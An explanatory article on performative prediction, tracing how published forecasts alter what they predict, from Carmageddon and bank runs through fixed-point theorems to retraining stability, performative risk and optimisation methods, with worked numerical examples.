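# When AI forecasts change the systems they forecast

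## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Performativity is the causal effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts. An official who predicts a traffic jam, or a bank whose software predicts that a borrower will default, may well affect the outcome because people act on the prediction, whereas an astronomer who predicts an eclipse has no effect on the moon. Economists and sociologists have argued about this since the 1920s. Computer scientists began studying it seriously around 2020, when software was already making predictions about people on a very large scale. The problem is hard to avoid for any AI system that supports decisions, because people are meant to act on its forecasts.

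In July 2011 the authorities in Los Angeles closed ten miles of Interstate 405, one of the busiest roads in the world, for a weekend of bridge works. The mayor predicted "an absolute nightmare", a county supervisor coined the word "Carmageddon", and the media repeated it for weeks, but the jam did not happen. *Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2014) compared traffic that weekend with ordinary summer weekends and found that it was down by more than half on the 405 on either side of the closed stretch. The closure itself caused some of that fall, since drivers who could not get through had less reason to use the road leading there. But traffic also fell on freeways more than 50 miles away and on many of the nearby streets that drivers would have used as detours. Ridership on the bus route parallel to the closure dropped by over 20 per cent, although the agency had added buses.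 People had stayed at home. They started driving again as soon as they saw that the roads were empty, and when the 405 closed again the next year, with milder warnings, traffic on the side streets rose.

A forecast of shortage can instead help cause the shortage. Tomas (2026) reported in *Chiang Rai Fuel Stations See Long Lines Over Fuel Shortage Hysteria* that drivers in Chiang Rai, in northern Thailand, queued at filling stations in early March 2026 after reports of rising international tensions made them fear for supplies. Two weeks later Thailand had a serious diesel shortage. In *Panic Buying and Delivery Delays Drive Diesel Shortages in Thailand*, Tomas (2026) blamed both panic buying and delivery problems, so some stations might have run dry even without the panic. The textbook example is the bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1948. Depositors who expect others to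 withdraw their money withdraw their own, and a bank that could have survived fails.

The bank run is a self-fulfilling forecast, one that makes its own outcome more likely because people act on it. Carmageddon was a self-defeating (or "self-negating") forecast, which makes its outcome less likely for the same reason. Neither kind is good or bad in itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. One model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, and staff follow them up. The patients stay well, so the forecast is wrong but the outcome is good. Another model estimates the chance that a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of a high estimate, the patient's death will be counted as a correct prediction.

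That second example shows why a track record can mislead. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that events may confirm a false prediction if expectations are self-fulfilling and refute a correct one if they are self-defeating. Judging a forecaster therefore requires knowing what would have happened if the forecast had not been made public.

### Morgenstern's objection

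The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this difficulty could not be overcome. His 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting") criticized the business forecasters of the day on several grounds. One was that economic samples were too small and too mixed to support statistical inference (Leonard 2010, *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*). Better data could in principle meet that complaint, but not his argument that "any widely accepted forecast itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (translation given in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). Suppose an institute with a good reputation announces that prices will rise in the autumn. Merchants hold back their stock until then, the extra supply arrives all at once, and prices do not rise. If the institute announces a corrected figure that allows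 for this reaction, merchants will react to that figure too, and so on without end.

Morgenstern illustrated this with the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out, so Holmes should go on to Dover after all. Each guess about the other's guess requires another, and Morgenstern thought that having more than two players would make the problem worse.

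The illustration is stronger than the argument needs, and it is misleading in one respect. Moriarty wants Holmes's plan to fail, whereas merchants want to make money and have no wish to prove the institute's forecast wrong. For some announced price, their pursuit of profit may lead to exactly that price.

### The replies of 1954

Two 1954 papers proved mathematically that this is possible. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered market prices. Herbert Simon, working separately, considered election forecasts, which can move some voters towards the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) and others towards the predicted loser (the underdog effect).

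Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no influence on events, from public predictions, which can alter them. A prediction can be public in this sense without being published. For example, a credit score that the applicant never sees is public if the bank uses it to set the interest rate. Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true.

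The response function R gives the outcome, R(f), that follows when a forecast f is published. A public forecast is correct when it equals the outcome it brings about, so that f = R(f). Such a forecast is called a fixed point of R.

The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Suppose the outcome must lie between 0 and 100, like the percentage of a road's capacity in use. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the outcome cannot be higher. So the gap between outcome and forecast, R(f) − f, is positive or zero when f is 0 and negative or zero when f is 100. Now suppose R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Then the gap is continuous too, and it cannot go from positive to negative without being zero for some forecast, which is therefore correct.

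*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the modern field, gives the same proof as a drawing exercise. Forecasts run along the bottom of a square and outcomes run up the side, so the two agree along the diagonal. Anyone who draws a line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, unless they lift the pencil or leave the square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

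When people respond to a forecast at a threshold, the outcome can jump in a way that leaves no correct forecast. Suppose every driver stays at home if the road is forecast to be at least 50 per cent full, and otherwise drives. A forecast of 50 or more leaves the road 20 per cent full, from lorries and buses that have to run, while any lower forecast leaves it 80 per cent full. No forecast is correct, because the outcome jumps from above the forecast to below it at the threshold without ever equalling it. If the rule is reversed, so that a forecast under 50 leads to 20 and a higher one leads to 80, then 20 and 80 are both correct forecasts. A bank run has this same structure, and the problem there is that the forecaster's choice determines which of the two outcomes happens.

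John Barrow, in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to choices at all, since choices are discrete. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a 1982 article, had also called Simon's use of the theorem misplaced. Barrow's objection is right about one chooser but much weaker about a crowd. If 10,000 drivers each have a different threshold for staying home, a slightly gloomier forecast keeps only a few more of them at home. The response then changes in tiny steps, and some forecast will be right to within one step, so the theorem holds up well. It holds up badly if all 10,000 follow the same app with the same cut-off, because they then all change their decision at once.

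Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always achieve calibration, even where the response jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within bounds. Calibration means that forecasts match outcomes on average. The same paper shows that calibrated forecasts can still be worthless. In the road example, if the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between announcing 50 and announcing just under 50, the outcomes are 20 and 80 in equal shares. Forecasts and outcomes then both average 50, but every forecast is wrong by 30 points.

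Smooth behaviour by each person does not guarantee that a correct public forecast exists in a full economy. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model with many markets and uncertain outcomes, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

### When the correct forecast exists but stays out of reach

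Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it, and the theorem gives no method for doing so. The obvious procedure is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to each forecast.

Take three response functions, with y for the outcome:

- y = 10 + 0.75f, where a higher forecast raises the outcome
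- y = 60 − 0.5f, where a higher forecast lowers it somewhat
- y = 100 − 1.5f, where a higher forecast lowers it a lot

All three have the same fixed point, 40, which means that a forecast of 40 produces an outcome of 40. We now start slightly off, at 36, and republish each outcome as the next forecast.

| Forecast | y = 10 + 0.75f | y = 60 − 0.5f | y = 100 − 1.5f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
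| Second | 37.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Third | 37.8 | 39.0 | 31.0 |
| Fourth | 38.3 | 40.5 | 53.5 |
| Fifth | 38.7 | 39.8 | 19.8 |
| Sixth | 39.1 | 40.1 | 70.4 |

With the first rule, the forecasts rise slowly towards 40. With the second, they alternate above and below 40, getting closer each time. With the third, the swings keep growing, and the next value would be below zero. If the outcome has to stay between 0 and 100, the forecasts end up alternating between those two extremes for ever, even though the correct answer lies between them.

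In each case, the difference between the outcome and 40 equals the difference between the forecast and 40 multiplied by the slope, the number in front of f. Repeatedly multiplying by 0.75 or −0.5 shrinks the difference toward zero, while multiplying by −1.5 makes it half as large again each round. Republishing therefore settles when the slope is between −1 and 1. The existence of a fixed point does not determine whether republishing settles.

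Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, had to defend their theorem on this point. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken them to mean that correct public prediction is possible provided that successive corrections to the forecast converge. They called this a tempting mistake. The third column shows that they were right, because the corrections diverge and yet a forecast of 40 is still correct if published at the start.

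Publishing the correct forecast at the start requires knowing the response function, and Palacio-Vera is rightly less optimistic about this than those who proved the theorem. The forecaster must know both how people will react and how far they will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief gives a different fixed point. If half the audience in the second example stops listening and the reaction halves, the rule becomes y = 60 − 0.25f. The correct forecast is then 48, and a forecaster who still announces 40 gets an outcome of 50.

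According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who wants the smallest squared error should correct fully for the reaction if it is known exactly, which makes the forecast right on average, but should publish a forecast that is wrong on average if the reaction is uncertain. In the second example, suppose the strength of the reaction varies unpredictably around 0.5. Because the reaction multiplies the forecast, a larger published number also magnifies the unpredictable part. Publishing a forecast a little below 40 makes it slightly wrong on average but also makes the outcome vary less.

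A forecaster who knows less than that can still be cautious by moving only half way from the old forecast to the latest outcome, which turns the third column into 36, 41, 39.75, 40.06. Caution by the public can have the same effect. Palacio-Vera models people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers choosing between two routes might. The swings go on for ever if everyone corrects last period's error in full, and die away if they correct only part of it. Agricultural economists of the 1930s found the same pattern in crop prices and called it the cobweb theorem. Farmers plant according to last year's price, so too much or too little reaches the market. But with a slope of −3, even forecasts that move only half way would swing for ever.

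The first column shows a less obvious problem, which is that a self-fulfilling reaction makes the forecaster look more skilled than they are. At 36 the forecast is four points from the fixed point, yet it misses the outcome by only one, because the outcome has moved most of the way toward it. In the extreme case the slope is 1 and the outcome is whatever anyone forecasts. This is roughly what happens in Palacio-Vera's model when everybody copies what they expect everybody else to do and fully believes the forecast. Every forecast is then correct, but none contains any information about the world beyond itself.

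### One forecast heard by all, or many that agree

The examples so far involve a single forecast that everyone hears, such as the Carmageddon forecast in Los Angeles. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that economists have pictured forecasting this way, with one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction about each person or case. A thousand shops may each run a private demand forecast and all order extra stock in the same week. The supplier then runs short, just as it would if a newspaper had predicted a shortage.

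This second route is harder for any one forecaster to notice. Suppose 1,000 farmers each forecast the price of a crop, and the price responds to the average of their forecasts by the third rule above, y = 100 − 1.5f. A farmer who raises their own forecast by 10 points lowers the price by only 0.015, so the farmer and the software that advises them can reasonably treat the price as independent of that forecast. But if all 1,000 use the last price as their next forecast, the price follows the right-hand column of the table. If only half of them do so while the rest keep forecasting 40, the slope changes from −1.5 to −0.75 and the price settles, even though no one's forecasting method has improved.

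Both routes can operate at once when many firms buy forecasts from one supplier or train similar models on similar data. This worry underlies some accounts of flash crashes, in which market prices collapse and recover within minutes or hours, and of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to factory.

There are four main ways to account for a decision-support system's influence on what it forecasts. Its developers can retrain the model on the data its use produces until its forecasts match the outcomes, which is the machine-learning version of republishing the last outcome as the next forecast. They can model how people react to forecasts and choose the forecast that will have the smallest error once people have responded. They can replace the single forecast with a forecast of what will happen under each action the user could take. Regulators and operators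 can also change the system in which the models act, by limiting how many models act alike and how fast they act.

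## Retraining until the model fits the world it creates

Developers can retrain a model without knowing why its data have changed. A fraud detector goes out of date because criminals adapt to it, and a demand forecast because tastes change. The usual remedy for both is to refit the model to recent data. Engineers call any such change in the data "distribution shift". A model's influence on its own data is one cause of it, so the simplest response to performativity is to keep retraining on schedule, as developers would for any other cause.

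The practical advantage of retraining is that it doesn't require knowing how people will react to a forecast, which is the knowledge Morgenstern's forecasters lacked. Most organisations already retrain their models. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) writes that for a model that influences its data "there is always one way to cope", namely to train, deploy and repeat. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the modern field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this loop settles on a stable model.

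### A lender in the loop

Their opening example is a bank that charges borrowers more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to push another 0.4 per cent of the group into default. If the bank predicts that f per cent will default, then 6 + 0.4f per cent do.

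The bank fits its first model to loans at the lowest rate, so the model predicts that 6 per cent of borrowers will default. Once the bank sets rates by that score, 8.4 per cent default. It retrains, predicts 8.4 per cent, and sees 9.36 per cent default. In the next two rounds, 9.74 and 9.90 per cent default. The forecasts are approaching 10 per cent, the only prediction that comes true when the bank acts on it.

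A real credit model makes a different prediction for each borrower, based on features such as income and existing debts, so a single response function is no longer enough. The distribution map replaces it. This is a rule that gives the data that results from using a given model. If θ is the list of numbers that define the model, called its parameters, then D(θ) is the population of borrowers and repayments that results when the bank uses that model. The map covers changes in features as well as outcomes. For example, applicants who learn that the bank counts open credit lines against them may close a few before applying.

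The map has sensitivity ε if changing the deployed model's parameters by some amount never shifts the data by more than ε times that amount. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure the shift with the "earth mover's distance". If each population is a heap of soil, this distance is the least work, in soil times distance carried, needed to turn one heap into the other. In the example with one number, ε is 0.4.

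A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Retraining it on that data returns the same model, as with the forecast of 10 per cent.

### When retraining settles

The 2020 theorem compares sensitivity with two properties of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The average loss can be pictured as a bowl over the range of possible models, with the best-fitting model at the bottom.

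- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere. In a sharply curved bowl, a sideways push hardly moves the bottom.
- Smoothness in the data, β, limits that push. It is the most that the slope of the bowl can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from.

The proof compares two models after one round of retraining. If their parameters differ by a distance d, deploying one instead of the other moves the data by at most εd, by the definition of sensitivity. This changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd at any point. The slope of the second model's loss is zero at its minimum, so the slope of the first model's loss at that point is at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, that point lies within βεd/γ of the first loss's minimum. Retraining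 moves each model to the minimum of its own loss, so the two retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ times the original distance. When that ratio is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together by at least that factor, and repeated retraining converges to the same point from any starting model.

With squared error in the lender example, γ and β are equal, so the ratio is 0.4. The gap between the forecast and 10 per cent shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.6, then 0.64, then 0.26. Closing 99 per cent of the gap takes 6 rounds at a ratio of 0.4, but 44 rounds at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A guarantee of convergence is of little use to a lender who must wait a year or more for each round of defaults. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that the same ratio determines whether a developer can attach valid margins of error to the predictions once the system has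 settled.

The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped. Its lowest point is always at one end of the permitted range, and the slightest change in the data can move it to the other end, so retraining jumps between the two forever even if the model's influence is tiny. The theorem also fails when decisions depend on a threshold, because a small change in the model can then cause a jump in the data that no finite ε can bound. This is a practical problem because organisations often use thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set figure.

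To test the loop on more realistic data, the 2020 team built a loan simulator from the credit histories of 18,357 people, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. The simulated bank predicts default from ten features using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants can change three of these features to lower their predicted risk: the number of their open credit lines, how much of their credit they use, and the number of their property loans. The parameter ε sets how far they change them. The simulation leaves out interest rates, and the changes don't affect anyone's likelihood of repaying. It therefore tested retraining against people who game a score, but not the opening example of a rate that causes defaults.

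Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. Only one of the values the researchers tried, 0.01, was low enough for the theorem to apply, so some runs settled without a guarantee that they would. The theorem covers the worst case, and retraining can still work when ε is well above the theorem's limit. But the researchers chose the formula for the applicants' behaviour, so the simulation doesn't show how large ε is for real borrowers.

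### Deploying every update or deploying rarely

So far the bank has seen the whole population before each retraining. In practice, data arrive gradually, and the bank must decide when a slightly better model is worth releasing. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compared two policies in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. "Greedy" deployment releases a new model after every data point. "Lazy" deployment collects a batch of data under the current model, uses it to improve the next version, and only then releases that version. The batches grow over time.

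Greedy and lazy deployment both converge to the stable model under the theorem's condition. After k releases, the expected squared distance from the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k under greedy deployment, and roughly as 1/k^α under lazy deployment with batches that grow as k^α. The table applies these formulas to a squared distance of 0.0001. Its figures are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out constants that can be large.

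| Policy | Releases | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data, provided the batches grow fast enough. Releases can be scarcer than data, because every new model takes engineering work and forces users to adapt again.

The strength of the model's influence also matters. In the analysis of greedy deployment, γ − εβ takes the place of the bowl's curvature. When influence is weak, this value is close to γ, and greedy deployment learns about as fast as it would in a world that did not react. Near the threshold, the value is close to zero, and each step makes little progress. Results from the loan simulator were consistent with this. Greedy deployment did better with ε at 0.001, while lazy deployment did much better with ε at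 100, far outside the range of the guarantee. A developer who expects strong reactions should therefore release less often, even though the instinct may be to update faster. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that training on data from earlier releases as well as the latest makes retraining converge for a wider range of problems.

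### When people react strongly

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard even when εβ/γ is only slightly above the threshold of 1. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Two other papers from 2026 nevertheless give some positive results for retraining above the threshold.

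Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. Suppose the lender's feedback is much stronger, so that 6 + 1.5f per cent of borrowers default when the forecast is f per cent. Plain retraining produces forecasts of 6, 15, 28.5 and 48.8 per cent, which keep rising until everybody defaults. With a penalty of strength δ, each new forecast is the latest outcome divided by 1 + δ. If δ is 2, the forecasts run 6, 5, 4.5, 4.25 and settle at 4. The penalty damps the feedback here, though developers normally use such penalties (known as regularisation) to stop a model from fitting noise.

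But when the bank predicts that 4 per cent of borrowers will default, 12 per cent do. Once retraining settles, the forecast is always too low by a factor of 1 + δ. Hardt proves that the forecasts end up proportional to the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. That is enough for ranking but not for pricing a loan. Hardt's example of ranking is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with the highest predictions. Even ranking can go wrong if some people react more strongly than others, because the penalty then shrinks the forecasts for those people by less than it should.

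Hardt also shows that the strength of the feedback can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. In the original lender example, the first three forecasts were 6, 8.4 and 9.36. Dividing the second rise, 0.96, by the first, 2.4, gives a feedback strength of 0.4. The bank can then calculate the stable forecast, 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10, and skip the remaining rounds. Any organisation with a record of its past models could try this test with little effort, but it assumes that nothing else changed between the rounds. A recession during that time, for example, would distort the result. With the stronger feedback, the same formula gives a stable forecast of 6/(1 − 1.5) = −12 per cent, which the bank could not use because a default rate cannot be negative.

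Farina and Perdomo instead let the developer choose among models at random. The models come from a "no-regret" method, whose average error in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. For suitably curved losses, refitting to all past data instead of only the latest batch is such a method. They prove that if the developer keeps every model the method has produced and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture becomes stable however people react, even if a small change in the model causes a sudden change in their behaviour.

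The road from the last section is 20 per cent full after a forecast of 50 or more and 80 per cent full after any lower one. If the first forecast is 50 and each later one is the average of all outcomes so far, the forecasts run 50, 20, 50, 40, 50, 44, 50 and approach 50. No fixed forecast would fit the resulting outcomes noticeably better, so this mixture of forecasts is stable. Nearly every forecast still misses by about 30 points, as it did with the coin toss, but no forecast can do better on this road. In other systems, a stable forecaster can be far worse than the available alternatives.

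### A model that its own data cannot contradict

The lender in the earlier example has settled on a forecast of 10 per cent. Only 6 per cent of these borrowers would default at the lowest rate, so the lender's own pricing causes four in every ten defaults. The lender can't see this in its recent records, because they contain no loans to these borrowers at the lowest rate, and every retraining confirms the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

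Known algorithms can efficiently find the calibrated forecasts that Perdomo proved always possible. Their calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many subgroups at once. For yes-or-no outcomes, they are stable too, but they may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest prediction error of any forecaster under comparison.

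A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose a school forecasts each student's chance of passing, and the forecasts are fully self-fulfilling because teachers match their effort to them. Half of the students with a forecast of 50 per cent pass, and all of those with a forecast of 100 per cent pass. If the school predicts 50 per cent for everyone, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated in every subgroup, but they do not distinguish students who will pass from those who will fail. Their average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here. Predicting 100 per cent for everyone, or zero for everyone, would have produced no error, but nothing in the school's data would show this.

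In airline pricing, retraining can create a poor situation rather than just fail to improve one, as in the cases above. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies an airline that sells identical seats at a full fare and at a discount, and must decide how many to hold back for full-fare customers. The airline forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales, but some customers are flexible and will pay the full fare only if the discount seats are gone. When the forecast is too low, the airline holds back fewer seats, more of the flexible customers find a discount, full-fare sales fall, and the next forecast is lower still.

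The conference version, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example. A flight has 100 seats, with a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only a discount seat arrive first, then 50 flexible customers who will buy at either fare, then 50 who buy only at full fare. The manager's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 customers of each of the other two kinds. Using Littlewood's rule, a standard formula, the manager reserves 70 seats for full-fare customers, but the best number is 95. The mistake is not very expensive, since selling 70 full-fare seats and 30 discount seats brings in 91, and the best policy brings in about 96.

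Now the manager starts to learn from sales. Under Littlewood's rule, the manager holds back a number of seats that full-fare demand will exceed on 70 per cent of flights. But full-fare sales hardly ever exceed the number held back, because those are the only seats left once the discount seats have sold. The records therefore make any number look too high, and the manager lowers it. In ten simulated runs that began with all 100 seats held back, the number drifted down towards zero, the worst possible value. Nearly everyone then flies at the discount, and the flight earns only a little over 70. The airline would have earned much more if it had never updated its wrong model.

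At the bottom of the spiral the forecast is accurate, because the manager expects almost no full-fare sales and gets almost none. Also counting the full-fare customers the airline turned away may not prevent the spiral, because a flexible customer who found a discount seat is still not recorded as full-fare demand.

Defenders of retraining can answer that a developer can at least check for stability. The developer needs only current data to fit the best model and see whether it beats the one in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that showing a model is performatively optimal (has the lowest error after deployment) requires comparing it with every other model on the data that each of those would have produced.

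The check is less reliable when the data come from a pilot. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a navigation company that tests a routing model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The paper shows that, in the worst case, the test group's reactions make the predictions come true while the wider population's reactions make them fail. A model could then look stable throughout the pilot but predict poorly after release.

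The better argument for retraining is that a stable model is nearly optimal when sensitivity is low. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the parameters of the stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In one of their examples, the forecast shifts the odds of a biased coin that would otherwise have a 70 per cent chance of heads. When ε is 0.05, the stable forecast is 71.1 per cent and the optimal one is 72.2 per cent. When ε is 0.25, they are 76.7 and 90 per cent. Retraining is therefore a sound policy for a model with weak influence, and most of the alarming examples assume strong influence.

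The airline is a case of strong influence, since full-fare sales rise and fall almost one for one with the number of seats held back. But the manager can't see this in the sales records, because the number of seats held back on each flight looks like a response to demand. To find out, the manager would have to hold back more seats than the forecast indicates on a few flights and see whether full-fare sales rise to match.

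## Modelling the reaction and optimising for it

An airline that ran this trial would go beyond retraining by learning how customers react to the number of seats it holds back. It could then choose the number that earns the most once they have reacted. Any developer whose model influences its own data can do the same.

Retraining compares candidate models on data that the current model helped to produce, but deploying any of those candidates would change the data. The comparison therefore leaves out part of what the developer will get. Performative risk includes that part. It is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

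PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss and z is a data point. The parameters θ appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. Any stable model is one of those available, so its performative risk can't be lower than the optimal model's.

An optimal model can exist even when no stable one does. On the road where drivers switch so suddenly that no forecast is correct, a forecast of 50 is off by 30 points. Every other forecast is off by more, so 50 is optimal. Farina and Perdomo give a similar example.

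Optimising can also work where retraining never settles. When the outcome was 100 − 1.5f, republishing the last outcome as the next forecast gave ever wider swings. If the random variation around that line is the same for every forecast, the expected squared error is (100 − 2.5f)² plus a constant. This has a single minimum at f = 40, so a forecaster who keeps moving towards lower error will reach it.

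### When the best forecast is false

Suppose a school tells each student their chance of passing an exam, and high forecasts encourage them. If the school announces f, a student passes with probability p = 0.2 + 0.5f. The only correct forecast is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The squared error is (1 − f)² if the student passes and f² if the student fails. The expected error is therefore p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p − 2pf + f². Substituting 0.2 + 0.5f for p cancels the f² terms and leaves 0.2 + 0.1f. The correct forecast, f = 0.4, has an expected error of 0.24, but announcing zero reduces it to 0.2, the lowest possible. A school that minimises this error therefore tells every student that they are certain to fail, even though one in five will pass.

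| Announced chance | Actual chance | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Squared miss, (p − f)² | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The expected error is the sum of the two columns before it. Compared with the correct forecast, announcing zero adds 0.04 to the error because it is false, but removes 0.08 because the results become easier to predict. This is possible only because the announcement changes how uncertain the result is. On the road with steady random variation, the announcement has no such effect, so the correct forecast is also optimal.

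A school that starts by announcing zero and then retrains will announce 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and its error will rise each time.

### Why the optimum is hard to find

A school that announces 0.4 can confirm from its own records that the forecast is stable, but those records don't show what would happen if it announced zero. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding an optimum, like certifying one, generally requires exploring the whole distribution map, even when the map is very smooth.

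The search is harder still if the error has more than one low point. Suppose the students react a little more strongly, so that they pass with probability 0.2 + 0.6f. The correct forecast is now 0.5, and the expected error is 0.2 + 0.2f − 0.2f². This error is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.2 at forecasts of 0 and 1. Retraining therefore converges to the forecast with the highest expected error.

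Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, even when the loss itself is bowl-shaped. They also found that this cannot happen if the data shift in a sufficiently regular way and the sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), because performative risk is then bowl-shaped too. This limit is half the sensitivity at which retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle. For squared error in the exam example the limit is 0.5, which is why the error with 0.2 + 0.5f is a straight line, between a bowl and a dome.

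### Following the slope

The most direct way to search is finite-difference descent, which means deploying a model and slightly altered versions of it, then moving in the direction that lowers the error. The school could announce 0.4 to some students and 0.3 to others, find errors of about 0.24 and 0.23, and lower its forecast. About 1,800 students would have to hear each announcement before the gap between the errors was even twice its standard error. A model with many parameters needs at least one such trial per parameter, or many trials in random directions.

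Two methods from 2026 get more out of each trial by using developers' knowledge of their own loss function. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who wants to maximise profit, so the loss is negative profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller makes £10 on each item and sells 100 a day. In a trial at £10.10, average sales fall to 99.2. The seller could have calculated without a trial that an extra 10p on 100 items is worth £10, but would always raise the price if that were the only figure considered. The trial shows that the lost sales cost about £8. Profit therefore rises by about £2, and the seller should raise the price.

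This method still requires the developer to choose a type of distribution for the data, such as the Poisson distribution for counts of sales. Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, drop that requirement and add a safeguard. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Collect data under the current model, and calculate how each nearby model would do if the data stayed the same.
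2. Deploy a slightly altered model for each parameter, to estimate how the reaction would change the loss.
3. Add the two effects, and deploy the model that looks best within a set distance of the current one.
4. Keep that model if the improvement is close enough to what the estimate predicted. If it isn't, go back and search a smaller area.

Under the paper's guarantee, getting the slope twice as close to zero takes 4 times as many rounds, with 16 times as much data in each. The guarantee covers only reaching a slope near zero, which may not be the lowest point. In the exam example, the top of the dome is also flat, and a search that starts on one side of the dome can't find a lower point on the other side.

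### Ruling out models without trying them

A wider search has to try models that may turn out badly. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who can learn what each slot machine pays only by playing it. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, pointed out that a developer learns more than the gambler does. Deploying a model reveals a full dataset, and the developer can calculate how any other model would have done on it. The other model's true performative risk may differ from this figure because deploying it would draw a different reaction, but the difference is at most L × ε × the distance between the two models, where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

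In the exam example, L is 1 and ε is 0.5. The school announces 0.4, and 40 per cent of students pass. On those results, announcing 1 would have had an error of 0.6. The two announcements are 0.6 apart, so the reaction can change the error by at most 0.3. The true error of announcing 1 is therefore at least 0.3, which is worse than the 0.24 error of announcing 0.4. The same calculation rules out every announcement above 0.9, so the school doesn't have to mislead students by testing any of them. It can't rule out announcing zero, whose error could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

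The algorithm starts with every model as a candidate and deploys a spread of them. It discards each model whose lowest possible error is above the best candidate's highest possible error. Then it halves its margin of error, deploys a finer spread of the remaining models, and repeats.

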